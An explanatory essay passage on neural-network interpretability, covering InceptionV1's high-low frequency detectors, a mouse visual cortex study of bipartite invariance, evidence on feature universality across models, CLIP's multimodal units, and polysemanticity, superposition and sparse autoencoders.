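The network could build a high-low frequency detector in at least two ways. The layer below might already contain units that respond to a change of texture at a certain angle, and the detector might combine several of those, much as the curve detectors combine smaller curves. Or the units below might respond to fine or coarse texture regardless of direction, and the detector would get its angle only from the positions of its positive and negative weights on them.

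The weights support the second account. Most of the lower units with strong connections to detector 110 fall into two groups. One group has positive weights on the left of the detector's window and negative weights on the right, and the other has the reverse. Schubert and colleagues found the same two groups of lower units for the other detectors, with the weights arranged at different angles. One group seemed to respond to high frequencies and the other to low ones.

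To check that they had not imagined the groups, they factorised the weights, which means approximating a large table of numbers by products of a few short lists. Write W(p, j) for the weight that connects lower unit j, at position p in the window, to a given detector. The factorisation looks for the best approximation of the form

W(p, j) ≈ S_H(p) · H(j) + S_L(p) · L(j).

The lists H and L give each lower unit's share in each group, and all the detectors use the same two lists. Each detector has its own grids, S_H and S_L, which show where in the window each group raises or lowers the activation. The method, a one-sided form of non-negative matrix factorisation, allows negative numbers in the grids but not in H and L. This restriction makes the result easier to read, since a lower unit belongs to a group either to some degree or not at all.

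The procedure makes no use of frequency. Yet when the team made a feature visualisation for each of the two weighted combinations, one showed generic fine texture and the other generic coarse texture. The team also measured how each combination responded to images with a single frequency throughout. The combination with the fine texture responded to high frequencies and the one with the coarse texture to low frequencies, while the angle of the pattern had little effect on either.

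In every detector the two grids are close to mirror images, so that where the high-frequency group has positive weights the low-frequency group has negative ones. A stripped-down detector for fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right would calculate

total = H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left,

where H_left now stands for the activity of the high-frequency group on the left, and so on. Let each group output 1 where its kind of texture is present and 0 elsewhere. Fur on the left and sky on the right give 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. Fur on both sides gives 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, and so does sky on both sides. Sky on the left and fur on the right give −2, which the network sets to zero. So the unit ignores texture as such and fires only for a change in the right direction.

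The factorisation explains why the finely patterned sides of the pictures are green and magenta. The high-frequency group also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, so a search for the image that most excites a detector produces those colours.

This account simplifies in some places. To follow connections across more than one step, the team left out the operation that sets negative numbers to zero. They call the result a poor approximation of the network's behaviour but a reasonable guide to influence. InceptionV1's condensing of the lower layer may also make two clean groups more likely to appear, although the team found similar groups in networks without that step. A few inputs don't fit neatly. For example, lower unit 181 already responds to contrasts of texture, and the first account would give it a stripe of positive weights down the middle of a detector's window. In the detector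 the team checked, it instead acts as another member of the high-frequency group.

### What the next layer does with them

Schubert and colleagues ranked the units of mixed3b by the size of their weights from the high-low detectors, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Eight of the top twenty help detect some kind of boundary. The others include units for bumps, shapes like lines and curves, and textures.

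Unit 345 in mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries. It has positive weights from units that detect edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, and from high-low detectors whose dividing line is vertical. Which side has the finer detail makes little difference to its response, which suits a boundary detector because either the object or the background may be in focus. Unit 314, which responds to double boundaries, has negative weights from high-low detectors in places where the object should continue unbroken, so a change of texture there reduces its activation.

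All of this evidence comes from reading weights and looking at pictures. Schubert and colleagues do not report removing the high-low detectors to see whether the boundary units fail, or building replacements by hand as Olah and Cammarata did for curves. *Zoom In* had stated that all seven arguments used for curves would apply to these units with some tweaking, but there is less published evidence for them than for curves.

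### A prediction about brains

If separately trained networks develop the same features, brains might develop them too. Olah and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, noting that some features found in networks, such as curve detectors, were already known in animals. Such matches are limited evidence, because the researchers knew what neuroscientists had found before they looked. They thought it would be more exciting if someone found a feature in a network that was unknown in biology and biologists then found it too, which they wrote would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

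Three years later, a group led from Baylor College of Medicine and Stanford described something similar in mice in the first version of *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. Ding, Tran and colleagues published the finished study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026. They wanted to learn which changes to an image a neuron tolerates.

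They worked on the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Textbooks describe two main kinds of cell there, and *How mice see* (2026), a press release from the University of Göttingen, explains the difference. A simple cell responds to an edge at one position in its receptive field, the part of the visual field that the cell covers. A complex cell responds to an edge at its preferred angle anywhere in its receptive field, so it is invariant to position. Researchers found these types by showing animals edges and stripes, so they could easily have missed other kinds of invariance.

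### Showing a neuron its own favourite images

Ding and colleagues' method takes two days. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons in V1. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks, which they call digital twins, to predict each neuron's response to a photograph. On 100 photographs kept out of the training, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after correcting for noise.

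A computer can show the twin millions of images, far more than a mouse will sit through. For each neuron, the group first searched for the image with the highest predicted response, using the kind of search that produces feature visualisations. They then looked for 20 images that would all excite the neuron but differ from each other as much as possible, by minimising

(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ / r*, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ).

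Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r* is the response to the best image, d is the distance in pixels between two images, and λ sets the weight given to variety. The first term falls to zero once every image reaches 85% of the best response. The second term pushes apart the two images that are currently most alike. Ding and colleagues adapted the procedure from work on artificial networks, and it serves the same purpose as the diversity term in feature visualisation.

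On the second day they showed the images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons. On average the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, less than the 85% that the twin had predicted. A classifier could also use the recorded population's activity to tell two of these images apart, with a median accuracy of 80%. So the mouse's visual system does register the differences that a single neuron tolerates, and the tolerance isn't just due to poor eyesight.

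For many neurons, the 20 images shared an unexpected structure. One part of the receptive field looked the same in all of them. In the other part the content varied, as though someone had cut each piece from a different place in one sheet of patterned cloth. The group calls this bipartite invariance and expresses it as

image = m_V · T + m_F · M,

where M is the neuron's best image and T is a sheet of texture, from which the computer cuts a new piece each time. The masks m_V and m_F pick out the variable part and the fixed part. If m_V covers the whole field, the fixed part disappears, and the formula describes a neuron that accepts any piece of its texture anywhere.

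### What the animals' neurons did

Ding and colleagues built images from both versions of the formula and showed them to the mice. The two-part images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, and the whole-texture images produced 31%, so for most of the neurons tested, a texture alone isn't enough to produce a comparable response.

The group also blanked out each part of a neuron's best image in turn. Without the fixed part, the response fell to 74%, and without the variable part it fell to 33%. In the two-part images, replacing the fixed part with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%, and replacing the variable part with another neuron's texture reduced it to 74%. The response therefore depends on both parts and their contents, although a neuron still responds fairly well to a texture chosen for a different neuron.

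The researchers had mostly picked neurons with unusually varied images for these experiments, which could have exaggerated the effect. But they got similar results when they repeated the tests with neurons drawn at random from the roughly 79% of imaged neurons that responded reliably and that the twin predicted well. Twins built from electrode recordings, rather than microscope imaging, also gave similar measures of two-part structure. These results make the two-part receptive field a solid finding about mice.

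### What only the model shows

The link with high-low frequency detectors depends on spatial frequency, and the evidence for it comes from the digital twin. Ding and colleagues took the two-part images for 1,200 randomly selected neurons and filled the fixed part of each image with the texture from the variable part. If this raised the image's median frequency, the variable part must have had the finer content. By this measure, 76.5% of neurons preferred higher frequencies in the variable part, and about 5% preferred them in the fixed part.

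When the group varied the frequency directly, the effects were much weaker. They put thousands of pieces of bird photographs into one part of the field, left the other part alone and computed the predicted response. Finer content in the fixed part went with a lower response in 79% of neurons, and finer content in the variable part went with a higher response in 65%. But the median correlations were only −0.14 and 0.09, so frequency accounts for about 2% and 1% (the squared correlations) of the variation in a typical neuron's predicted response.

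In the most direct test, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds with hand-marked outlines and replaced both bird and background with stripes. They made four sets of two million images: one with the same stripes throughout, one in which the two regions differed in frequency, one in which they differed in angle, and one in which they differed in both. They then found the image with the highest predicted response for each neuron. For 99.1% of neurons, that image had a boundary between different stripes. The stripes differed in frequency alone for 39.2% of neurons, in angle alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

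Because three of the four sets contain boundaries, a neuron with no preference would have a boundary in its winning image about 75% of the time and a difference in frequency about half the time. For the mouse neurons, the figures are 99.1% and 77.5%, so the preference is clear but less overwhelming than 99.1% alone would suggest. Differences in angle also matter, since they appear in the winning images of about 60% of the neurons.

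The twin's architecture and the photographs don't create the preference by themselves. Ding and colleagues checked this because the twin, like InceptionV1, where the high-low detectors were first found, is a convolutional network fitted with ImageNet photographs. They simulated 60 simple cells and 60 complex cells, trained the same kind of network on their responses and ran the same tests. The simulated cells showed hardly any bias in frequency between the two parts, and most of them preferred a single set of stripes without a boundary.

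Even so, the mice never saw the striped images. In the University of Göttingen press release, Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says that experiments in real mouse brains confirmed the properties the model had predicted. They did confirm the two-part structure. But the evidence from the mice for the frequency preference, which the release calls the key factor, is only indirect. Many of the images that drove their neurons happened to have finer content in the variable part.

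### How close the match is

Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries. They make the comparison in a few lines of their discussion and report no experiment on artificial units. They had made a stronger claim in the abstract of an earlier draft, the preprint *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, April 2025). There they wrote that similar patterns strongly activate certain artificial units, which suggested "universal visual representations" in both kinds of system. The preprint's main text supports this only by citing Schubert and colleagues, and the published abstract omits the sentence.

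The two descriptions also refer to different properties. A high-low detector responds to a contrast between high and low frequencies, and as far as anyone has shown, the exact pattern on either side doesn't matter much. A bipartite neuron tolerates shifts of a texture on one side but needs a particular pattern in a particular place on the other. A neuron could have this property even if the detail were equally fine on both sides. If mouse neurons were plain high-low detectors, both sides should tolerate shifts. The group tested this in the twin by using a movable texture on each side, and according to the 2025 preprint, the predicted response fell to 69% of the response to the two-part images.

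The proportions of cells don't correspond well either. In InceptionV1 the high-low detectors are a small, specialised family in a layer with well over a hundred units. In the mouse, about three quarters of the neurons tested show a bias towards finer texture on one side. This bias could be a general property of mouse V1 that the high-low detectors show in a purer form, but the study doesn't establish this. We also don't know whether the brain builds its version the same way. Ding and colleagues analysed a map of the wiring in one mouse's visual cortex and found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed them. But the map did not yet include enough of each neuron's inputs to show where its two parts come from, so the wiring can't be compared with the high-frequency and low-frequency groups in InceptionV1.

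The artificial units were found before the mouse neurons, which fits the 2020 prediction, but nobody had written down which animal, brain region or response would count as a success. Ding and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and present it as a search for invariances, not as a test of universality. Because they weren't looking for high-low frequency detectors, they had less reason to steer their analysis towards them. But it also means that someone noticed the resemblance afterwards, when there was a long catalogue of artificial units to compare the neurons with. The two lines of work weren't wholly separate either, since Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the mouse study, is among the people Olah and colleagues thanked in 2020 for discussing links with neuroscience.

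The mouse study is thus moderate evidence that brains and networks use a similar cue, but it falls short of the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had in mind. Two experiments would make the comparison much more precise. One would show mice the drawings that Schubert and colleagues used, with the dividing line at every angle. The other would run the two-part analysis on the fifteen units in mixed3a, which requires no further animal experiments.

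### How new the concept was

The high-low frequency detectors surprised their discoverers, but people had evidently used the same cue long before, and some had studied it. Ding and colleagues cite psychological research from 1986 on how differences in spatial frequency affect what people see as an object, and note that people often take the finer region to be the object and the coarser one to be the background. Photographers call the look of an out-of-focus background "bokeh", and Schubert and colleagues mention that designers of virtual reality use blur to suggest depth.

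The work on InceptionV1 added the more specific finding that a network trained only to label photographs learns to detect a change of frequency as a separate feature in its early layers, then combines it with edges and colour to find boundaries. This description is easy to grasp, but nobody seems to have tested whether people who learn it can predict when the units will fire. The closest thing to a practical use so far is in the mouse research. In their preprint, Ding and colleagues cite the proposal by Schubert and colleagues that such units mark natural boundaries, and note that it agrees with their own findings in the mouse. If the artificial units helped them see what the neurons might be for, then a concept from a network helped people understand something outside it, but it isn't clear from the papers whether the idea came from the network.

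## The same features in different networks

Training starts from random weights, and a second run from different random weights produces a different network that performs about as well. If the high-low frequency detectors had formed in only one run, they might be an accident of that run, and anyone who learned the concept from them would have learned a quirk of one network. Universality therefore matters more for teaching people than for repairing a single faulty model, where an engineer wants to find the quirks.

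Universality requires networks that start from different random weights, and ideally differ in design, data and task, to develop the same feature independently. Features can also be reused in other ways. Within a single network, one wheel feature can help detect cars, buses and bicycles, because every unit in the next layer can put a weight on it. A car unit in mixed4c, for example, has positive weights from wheel features in the lower part of its field and from car window features in the upper part. Features can also be reused across tasks. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained to label photographs to some other job, which shows that its features are useful for more than labelling, but the adapted network inherits those features rather than developing them independently.

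### Sightings in other networks

In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They showed examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, image classifiers whose designs differ a good deal from InceptionV1's. They also found high-low frequency detectors in the same networks. A couple of low-level features also formed in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

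*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the detectors appear about 33% of the way through InceptionV1 and InceptionV4 (layer number divided by total layers), and about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. Each network has a family of detectors covering the full circle, though the exact angles vary. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, Schubert and colleagues found only candidates, for three directions. They also repeated their factorisation of the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet, and each time found one group of inputs for fine texture and one for coarse, arranged almost as mirror images. This is the strongest of the early evidence because it shows that the networks both respond to the same thing and build the feature in the same way.

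Still, the researchers knew what they were looking for and judged the resemblances by eye. They didn't count how many of InceptionV1's units had no counterpart elsewhere, so the examples can't show whether curves are typical. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this limit and called their evidence anecdotal, though they could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" if the strongest form of universality turned out to be true.

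### Matching units by their activations

To count shared features, one needs a rule for deciding which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in another. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, had proposed such a rule well before the circuits program began. They trained four copies of a network much like AlexNet on ImageNet and changed only the random starting weights. All four ended up with nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then ran the same images through two of the copies and calculated the correlation between each unit in one and each unit in the same layer of the other:

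r = E[(x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ)] / (σₓσᵧ).

Here x and y are the two units' activations at the same place in the same image, μ is a unit's average activation, and σ is its standard deviation. Units whose activations rise and fall together have r = 1, and unrelated units have r = 0. In the table, a unit is matched if its correlation with some unit in the other copy is above 0.5, a modest standard.

| Convolutional layer | Units with a match | Units without one |
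|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 63% | 37% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 4 | 8% | 92% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% |

Although these networks had the same design, data and task, most units in the later layers, where one would look for units that detect wheels and dog heads, had no close counterpart.

Some of the mismatch probably arises because networks divide the same work differently among their units. Suppose one network has curve units for 0, 36 and 72 degrees and so on, while another has them for 18, 54 and 90. No unit has an exact match, but a mixture of the two nearest units in the other network would predict its activation quite well. Li and colleagues tested for this by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Good predictions needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the three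 later layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons they said they did not fully understand. So the early layers of the two copies share small groups of directions even where they don't share single units, but whether the later layers do too remained an open question.

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) extended the search to eight networks with little in common. Five analyse images and learned from labels, from captions, or from images alone. The other three generate images. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images, passed these to the other networks and correlated the units' activations across images and positions. They kept a pair of units only if each was among the other's five closest matches, then merged units that seemed to duplicate each other. Typically about 50 shared concepts remained for a given set of models and images.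 For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish, a person's head and hand, contours and skin tone.

About 50 concepts is very few compared with the thousands of units in each model, although requiring a unit to match in every model at once is a strict test. The group also used the matches to control a generator. They searched for an image in which a chosen unit was less active, and in this way emptied the beer from a glass and removed the food from a plate.

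A follow-up on much larger models gives a better idea of proportions. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched vision models of up to 5 billion parameters and language models of up to 30 billion, and kept only pairs in which each unit was the other's single nearest neighbour. The number of shared units R grew with the total number of units N roughly as

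R = cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

At α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls to 40% of what it was. In two runs of the same small language model, 17% of the units matched (517 of 3,072), compared with 5% in a version with 32 times as many units. Untrained networks, and trained networks given shuffled inputs, had few matches and no such trend, so the procedure alone doesn't produce the result.

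The shared units also became more selective as models grew, while the other units became less selective in the vision models and stayed at a low level in the language models. For the vision models, another AI model, GPT-5.4, judged selectivity by deciding whether the 20 images that most activated each unit had a single feature in common. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 predicted which new images would activate a unit with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to compare groups of units, but not to rely on its judgment of any single unit. DINOv3, a recent vision model whose training keeps its intermediate layers close to their earlier state, is an exception to the trend and shows no clear growth in shared units.

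### Why correlated features may differ

Correlation measures whether two units fire on the same images, and units that detect different things can do that if those things usually occur together. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 image patches show dogs, and the dog unit fires on those 100 while the fur unit fires on the same 100 and on 20 patches of bear and cat. The correlation is 0.90, far above the threshold that Li and colleagues used, even though the units detect different features. An image of a shaved dog or a fur coat would activate only one of them, but ordinary photo collections contain few of either.

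*Rosetta Neurons* reports a matched pair of units, one in a generator and one in an analysing network, that fired where a dog's tongue would normally be in a picture where no tongue was visible. Both units responded to the same feature, but that feature was not quite "tongue". Correlations above 0.9 would not have revealed this, and a person taught the concept from the strongest examples would have learned it wrongly.

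A low correlation can mislead too. If a unit mixes a shared feature with other signals peculiar to its network, the mixture hides the match. In the model that Dravid, Bahri and colleagues use to explain their results, the expected correlation between two such units is

1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′)),

where s is the variance in the first unit's activation that comes from the shared feature, divided by the variance from everything else, and s′ is the same ratio for the second unit. If the shared feature makes up half the variance in both, s and s′ are 1 and the correlation is only 0.5. If it makes up four fifths, they are 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Some of the unmatched units in the table above may therefore contain shared features that a comparison unit by unit can't pick out.

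Olah and colleagues set a higher standard for universality. They say researchers should first characterise several features in detail, then show that the same features, rather than merely correlated ones, form in many models, and finally show that the same weights connect them. The work on high-low frequency detectors partly meets this standard, but almost nothing published on later layers does.

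One can also compare what features do. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, worked with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. He trained several on the same layer of the same vision model, paired up features that pointed in similar directions, removed each from the model in turn and compared the effects on its output. A pair passed if

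Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

where δ is the change from removing one feature and δ′ the change from removing its partner. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. When Li shuffled the partners, none did.

Two features can fail this kind of test even when they point in exactly the same direction. At the layer itself, the same error measure equals 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c measures how closely the directions align, ρ measures how closely the features match in where they fire, and r is the ratio of their strengths. With c = 1, r = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the error is 0.4, which is too high to pass. All of these dictionaries described the same network, so when dictionaries from two different networks differ, the method may account for part of the difference.

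### One dictionary for several models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided matching afterwards by training one dictionary on three models at once. The models were DINOv2, which learned from images alone, SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. At each step the computer picks one model at random, turns its activations into a list Z of active features, and tries to reconstruct the activations of all three from that list. The training reduces the total error

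L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZDⱼ‖,

where Aⱼ holds the activations of model j and Dⱼ is that model's version of the dictionary. A feature that helps to reconstruct all three models lowers the error most, so the procedure favours shared features from the start.

Of the 6,144 features, more than 1,000 fired about equally often in all three models. Equal frequency is a weak test because two features can each fire on 5% of images without ever firing on the same one. So Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a feature that fired in one model fired in the other two at the same place in the same image. The 100 or so most important features did so 50% to 80% of the time, but the averages were only 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

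They report that the features that fire together most often also contribute most to reconstructing the activations, with a correlation of 0.63 overall and 0.89 among features with more than 1,000 joint firings. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because both quantities are higher for a feature that fires often, whatever it detects.

Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with dictionaries trained on each model alone. Only 23% of the shared dictionary's features had a reasonably close counterpart in the dictionary for SigLIP, 26% in the one for DINOv2 and 38% in the one for the ViT. They suggest that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. Joint training could also create compromises that no single model uses, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the mismatch may also be ordinary variation between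 training runs, since Karl Li found that even two dictionaries trained in the same way on one model differ.

Some features fired almost only in DINOv2. They responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, the tilt of a scene and the top faces of boxes. DINOv2 learns by matching different views and crops of an image, which could well make geometric features useful. So a feature found in just one model may reflect what that model learned to do rather than being an accident.

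### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and words

Most of the features discussed so far depend on how things look. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, appeared to have more abstract ones. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned images to represent each image similarly to its caption. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied the image network with feature visualisation and dataset examples. One of its units responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider". This closely resembles a famous finding in neuroscience. In 2005, researchers reported a cell in a human patient that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

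A costume, a sketch and a row of letters can share a meaning while having hardly any shapes or textures in common. Goh and colleagues found other units for emotions, regions of the world, holidays and public figures. This extends the first claim of the circuits program well beyond curves and fur. It also matters for teaching, since the concepts people most want to learn from a network are unlikely to be simple patterns of pixels. The evidence that such units are universal is weaker. Thasarathan and colleagues found features in SigLIP that fire both for a thing and for writing about it, but these were among the features more characteristic of SigLIP than of the other two models. They may form only in networks that learn from captions.

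The descriptions of CLIP's units are also open to dispute. The units called "multimodal" receive only pixels, and a written name reaches them as a picture of letters, although the term suggests that they receive text as well as images. The Spider-Man unit also responds to ordinary spiders, so it might track a cluster of associations rather than a character. Goh and colleagues reported a similar pattern in a unit they named after Donald Trump, which fires most strongly for Trump and more weakly for political associates. They also noted that CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with combinations of units rather than a separate unit for each person.

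CLIP's ability to read also makes its features harder to interpret. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This could mean that the word and the object share a representation, or only that CLIP has learned to rely on captions printed in pictures. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) found in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* that the image network was also good at matching pictures of nonsense words to their spelling, which it can't do by meaning. They identified sets of directions that isolate the ability to read or remove it. Spelling and meaning are therefore at least partly separable in the layer as a whole, even though some single units respond to both.

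### Do whole representations converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, whatever their design and even if one learns from images and another from text. They proposed that this happens because all the models are approaching a shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

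Their main measure doesn't match features at all. For each item, it lists the k most similar items according to model A and the k most similar according to model B, and works out what share of the lists overlap:

alignment = average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Stronger language models agreed more closely with vision models on this measure, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues asked whether that was strong or weak agreement.

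Gröger and colleagues (2026) questioned the trend in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by comparing the scores with what chance would produce. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that using bigger models and searching many layers both inflate the scores. After correction, measures of overall geometry mostly stopped rising with scale, while agreement about which items are neighbours kept rising. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can produce this result when applied to the best score over many layers, so overall convergence remains an open question.

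The link between vision and language looks weaker than it did in 2024. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend weakens for more recent models and benchmarks, even in the original set-up. It uses a photograph of a car to show how neighbours can differ. A vision model may retrieve another car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same make in any pose.

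Shared design may also account for some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. But this objection depends on the measure, since Dravid, Bahri and colleagues found few matches in untrained networks when they compared single units. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even real convergence would not establish a single underlying reality, and that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations.

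The larger problem for the circuits program is that layers can agree perfectly without sharing any units. Rotating all of a layer's activations together preserves the distances between images, and therefore each image's neighbours, but makes each unit a mixture of the old ones. Evidence for the Platonic hypothesis therefore lends little support to the claim that networks share particular features a person could learn one at a time.

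### Shared concepts tend to be familiar ones

A large test on vision models is more relevant to teaching. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 models. For each model, they calculated how similarly it represented each pair of images, then summarised the similarities with 50 dimensions, each of which gives every image a value of zero or more. They scored each of the 8,100 dimensions by how well it recurred in the other models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agreed only to about 0.84, so the best dimensions reached 64% of the achievable score.

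Mahner and colleagues then showed people the 64 top images for each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what the images had in common. Raters found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped images by a recognisable kind of object or idea, sometimes together with a similar look. Agreement between raters was moderate. No difference in design, training task, data, size or accuracy explained which dimensions recurred. Models with more of the shared dimensions were better at predicting both brain activity in macaques and human judgments of similarity.

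This supports using recurrence as a filter. Someone who wants to teach people concepts from a network can train the network several times and set aside any concepts that appear only once. Those that remain are more likely to make sense to people. But the unshared dimensions mattered just as much to a model's pattern of similarities as the shared ones, so a person who learned only the shared concepts would miss a good part of how each model organises images.

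The shared concepts are also mostly ones people already have, such as animals and food. Raters could name these concepts because they knew them, but they might well have marked a new concept as having "no common theme", even if it was real and useful. High-low frequency detectors at first confused even the experts who found them, even though they recur across networks.

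## A unit for both cats and cars

Most of the units described so far respond to one kind of thing. Unit 55 of mixed4e, a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to three: cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to Olah and colleagues, feature visualisation shows a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodywork, but no subtle property that all three share, such as a pair of bright round spots.

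A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The description "cat faces, cat legs or the fronts of cars" is true of this unit, 4e:55, and a person could probably use it to predict when the unit will be active. Its connections are harder to interpret. Suppose two connected units each respond to five unrelated things. The single weight (or small grid of weights) between them links each of the five things the first unit responds to with each of the five for the second, making 25 pairings. Training may have set the weight because one pairing was useful, with the other 24 as side effects.

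If 4e:55 had a positive weight to a hypothetical later unit for sports cars, the fronts of cars would raise that unit's activation, as they should, but so would every cat, unless another unit that responds to cats had a negative weight there. To explain one such connection, a researcher has to find the unit that cancels its side effects, and that unit may be polysemantic too. Olah and colleagues concede that polysemantic units significantly limit what they can work out about a network. They hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features or to train networks that never mix features.

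### The car circuit

The car unit in mixed4c, which looks for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, is about as clean as high-level units get. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of units that mostly detect dogs, although one would expect it to build a better car unit from this one.

InceptionV1 has a unit just for cars before it mixes cars with dogs in later, polysemantic units. The mixing therefore probably brings some advantage, rather than being a by-product of failing to separate the two. Olah and colleagues think it saves units. The network needs many units to distinguish its many breeds of dog. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, those units can also carry information about cars, and a later layer can still distinguish which of the two was present. The researchers call this superposition.

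This explanation is an inference from the weights. If mixing saves units, a network with more units to spare should mix less. Training wider versions of InceptionV1 and checking whether they still mix cars with other concepts could test this, but *Zoom In* reports no such experiment.

### Three features in two units

A small example shows how a layer can hold more features than it has units. Give a layer two units, so that its activations are a point in a plane, and store three features in it as arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the others:

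w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

When several features are active, the layer's activations are the sum of the features' arrows. A later unit reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of these activations, with the coordinates of that feature's arrow as the weights. As usual, the unit then sets a negative total to zero, an operation called a ReLU.

| Active features | Layer's activations | Readings | After the ReLU |
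|---|---|---|---|
| The first | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One active feature reads as exactly 1, and the ReLU removes the interference in the other two readings. With two active, each reads as only half its true value. With all three active, the arrows cancel and the layer looks just as it does when nothing is there. Both units are polysemantic, since the first one's activation rises with the first feature and falls with the other two. (The example lets activations go below zero, which a unit in InceptionV1 cannot do.)

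The scheme works well when features are rare. If each feature is active on 1% of images, independently of the others, then about 3% of images contain at least one feature and only about 0.03% contain two or more. So the readings are wrong for roughly 1% of the images that contain any feature. Larger layers have room for many more features, because a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other but a vast number that are nearly at right angles.

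The ReLU is essential. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an even smaller case, in which a single unit stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU applied to h reads the first feature and a ReLU applied to −h reads the second. These readings are wrong only when both features are active. As the features get rarer, the share of each feature's variation that the readings capture approaches 100%, while a weighted sum without the ReLU never captures more than half.

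Shi and colleagues also point out that a layer can have polysemantic units without superposition. If two units each represent one feature and the feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees in the plane, both units respond to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back recovers each feature perfectly. The car circuit shows that InceptionV1 mixes features, but showing that this saves units would require finding more recoverable features than units.

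On either account, the first claim of the circuits program is partly right, because the features are still directions. But looking for them one unit at a time doesn't work.

### How a sparse autoencoder searches for directions

In the example, the three arrows are known in advance. In a trained network they aren't, and a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find them from the activations alone. It works as follows:

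1. Run many images through the network and save the activations x of one layer, one list of numbers for each position in each image.
2. Multiply x by a table of weights, add a constant to each result and apply a ReLU. This gives a new list z = ReLU(Wx + b), usually much longer than x. Each entry zⱼ is the activation of one candidate feature.
3. Rebuild the original activations as a weighted sum of directions, x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + c. The directions d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary.
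4. Adjust W, b, c and the dictionary to reduce the loss, and repeat with more activations.

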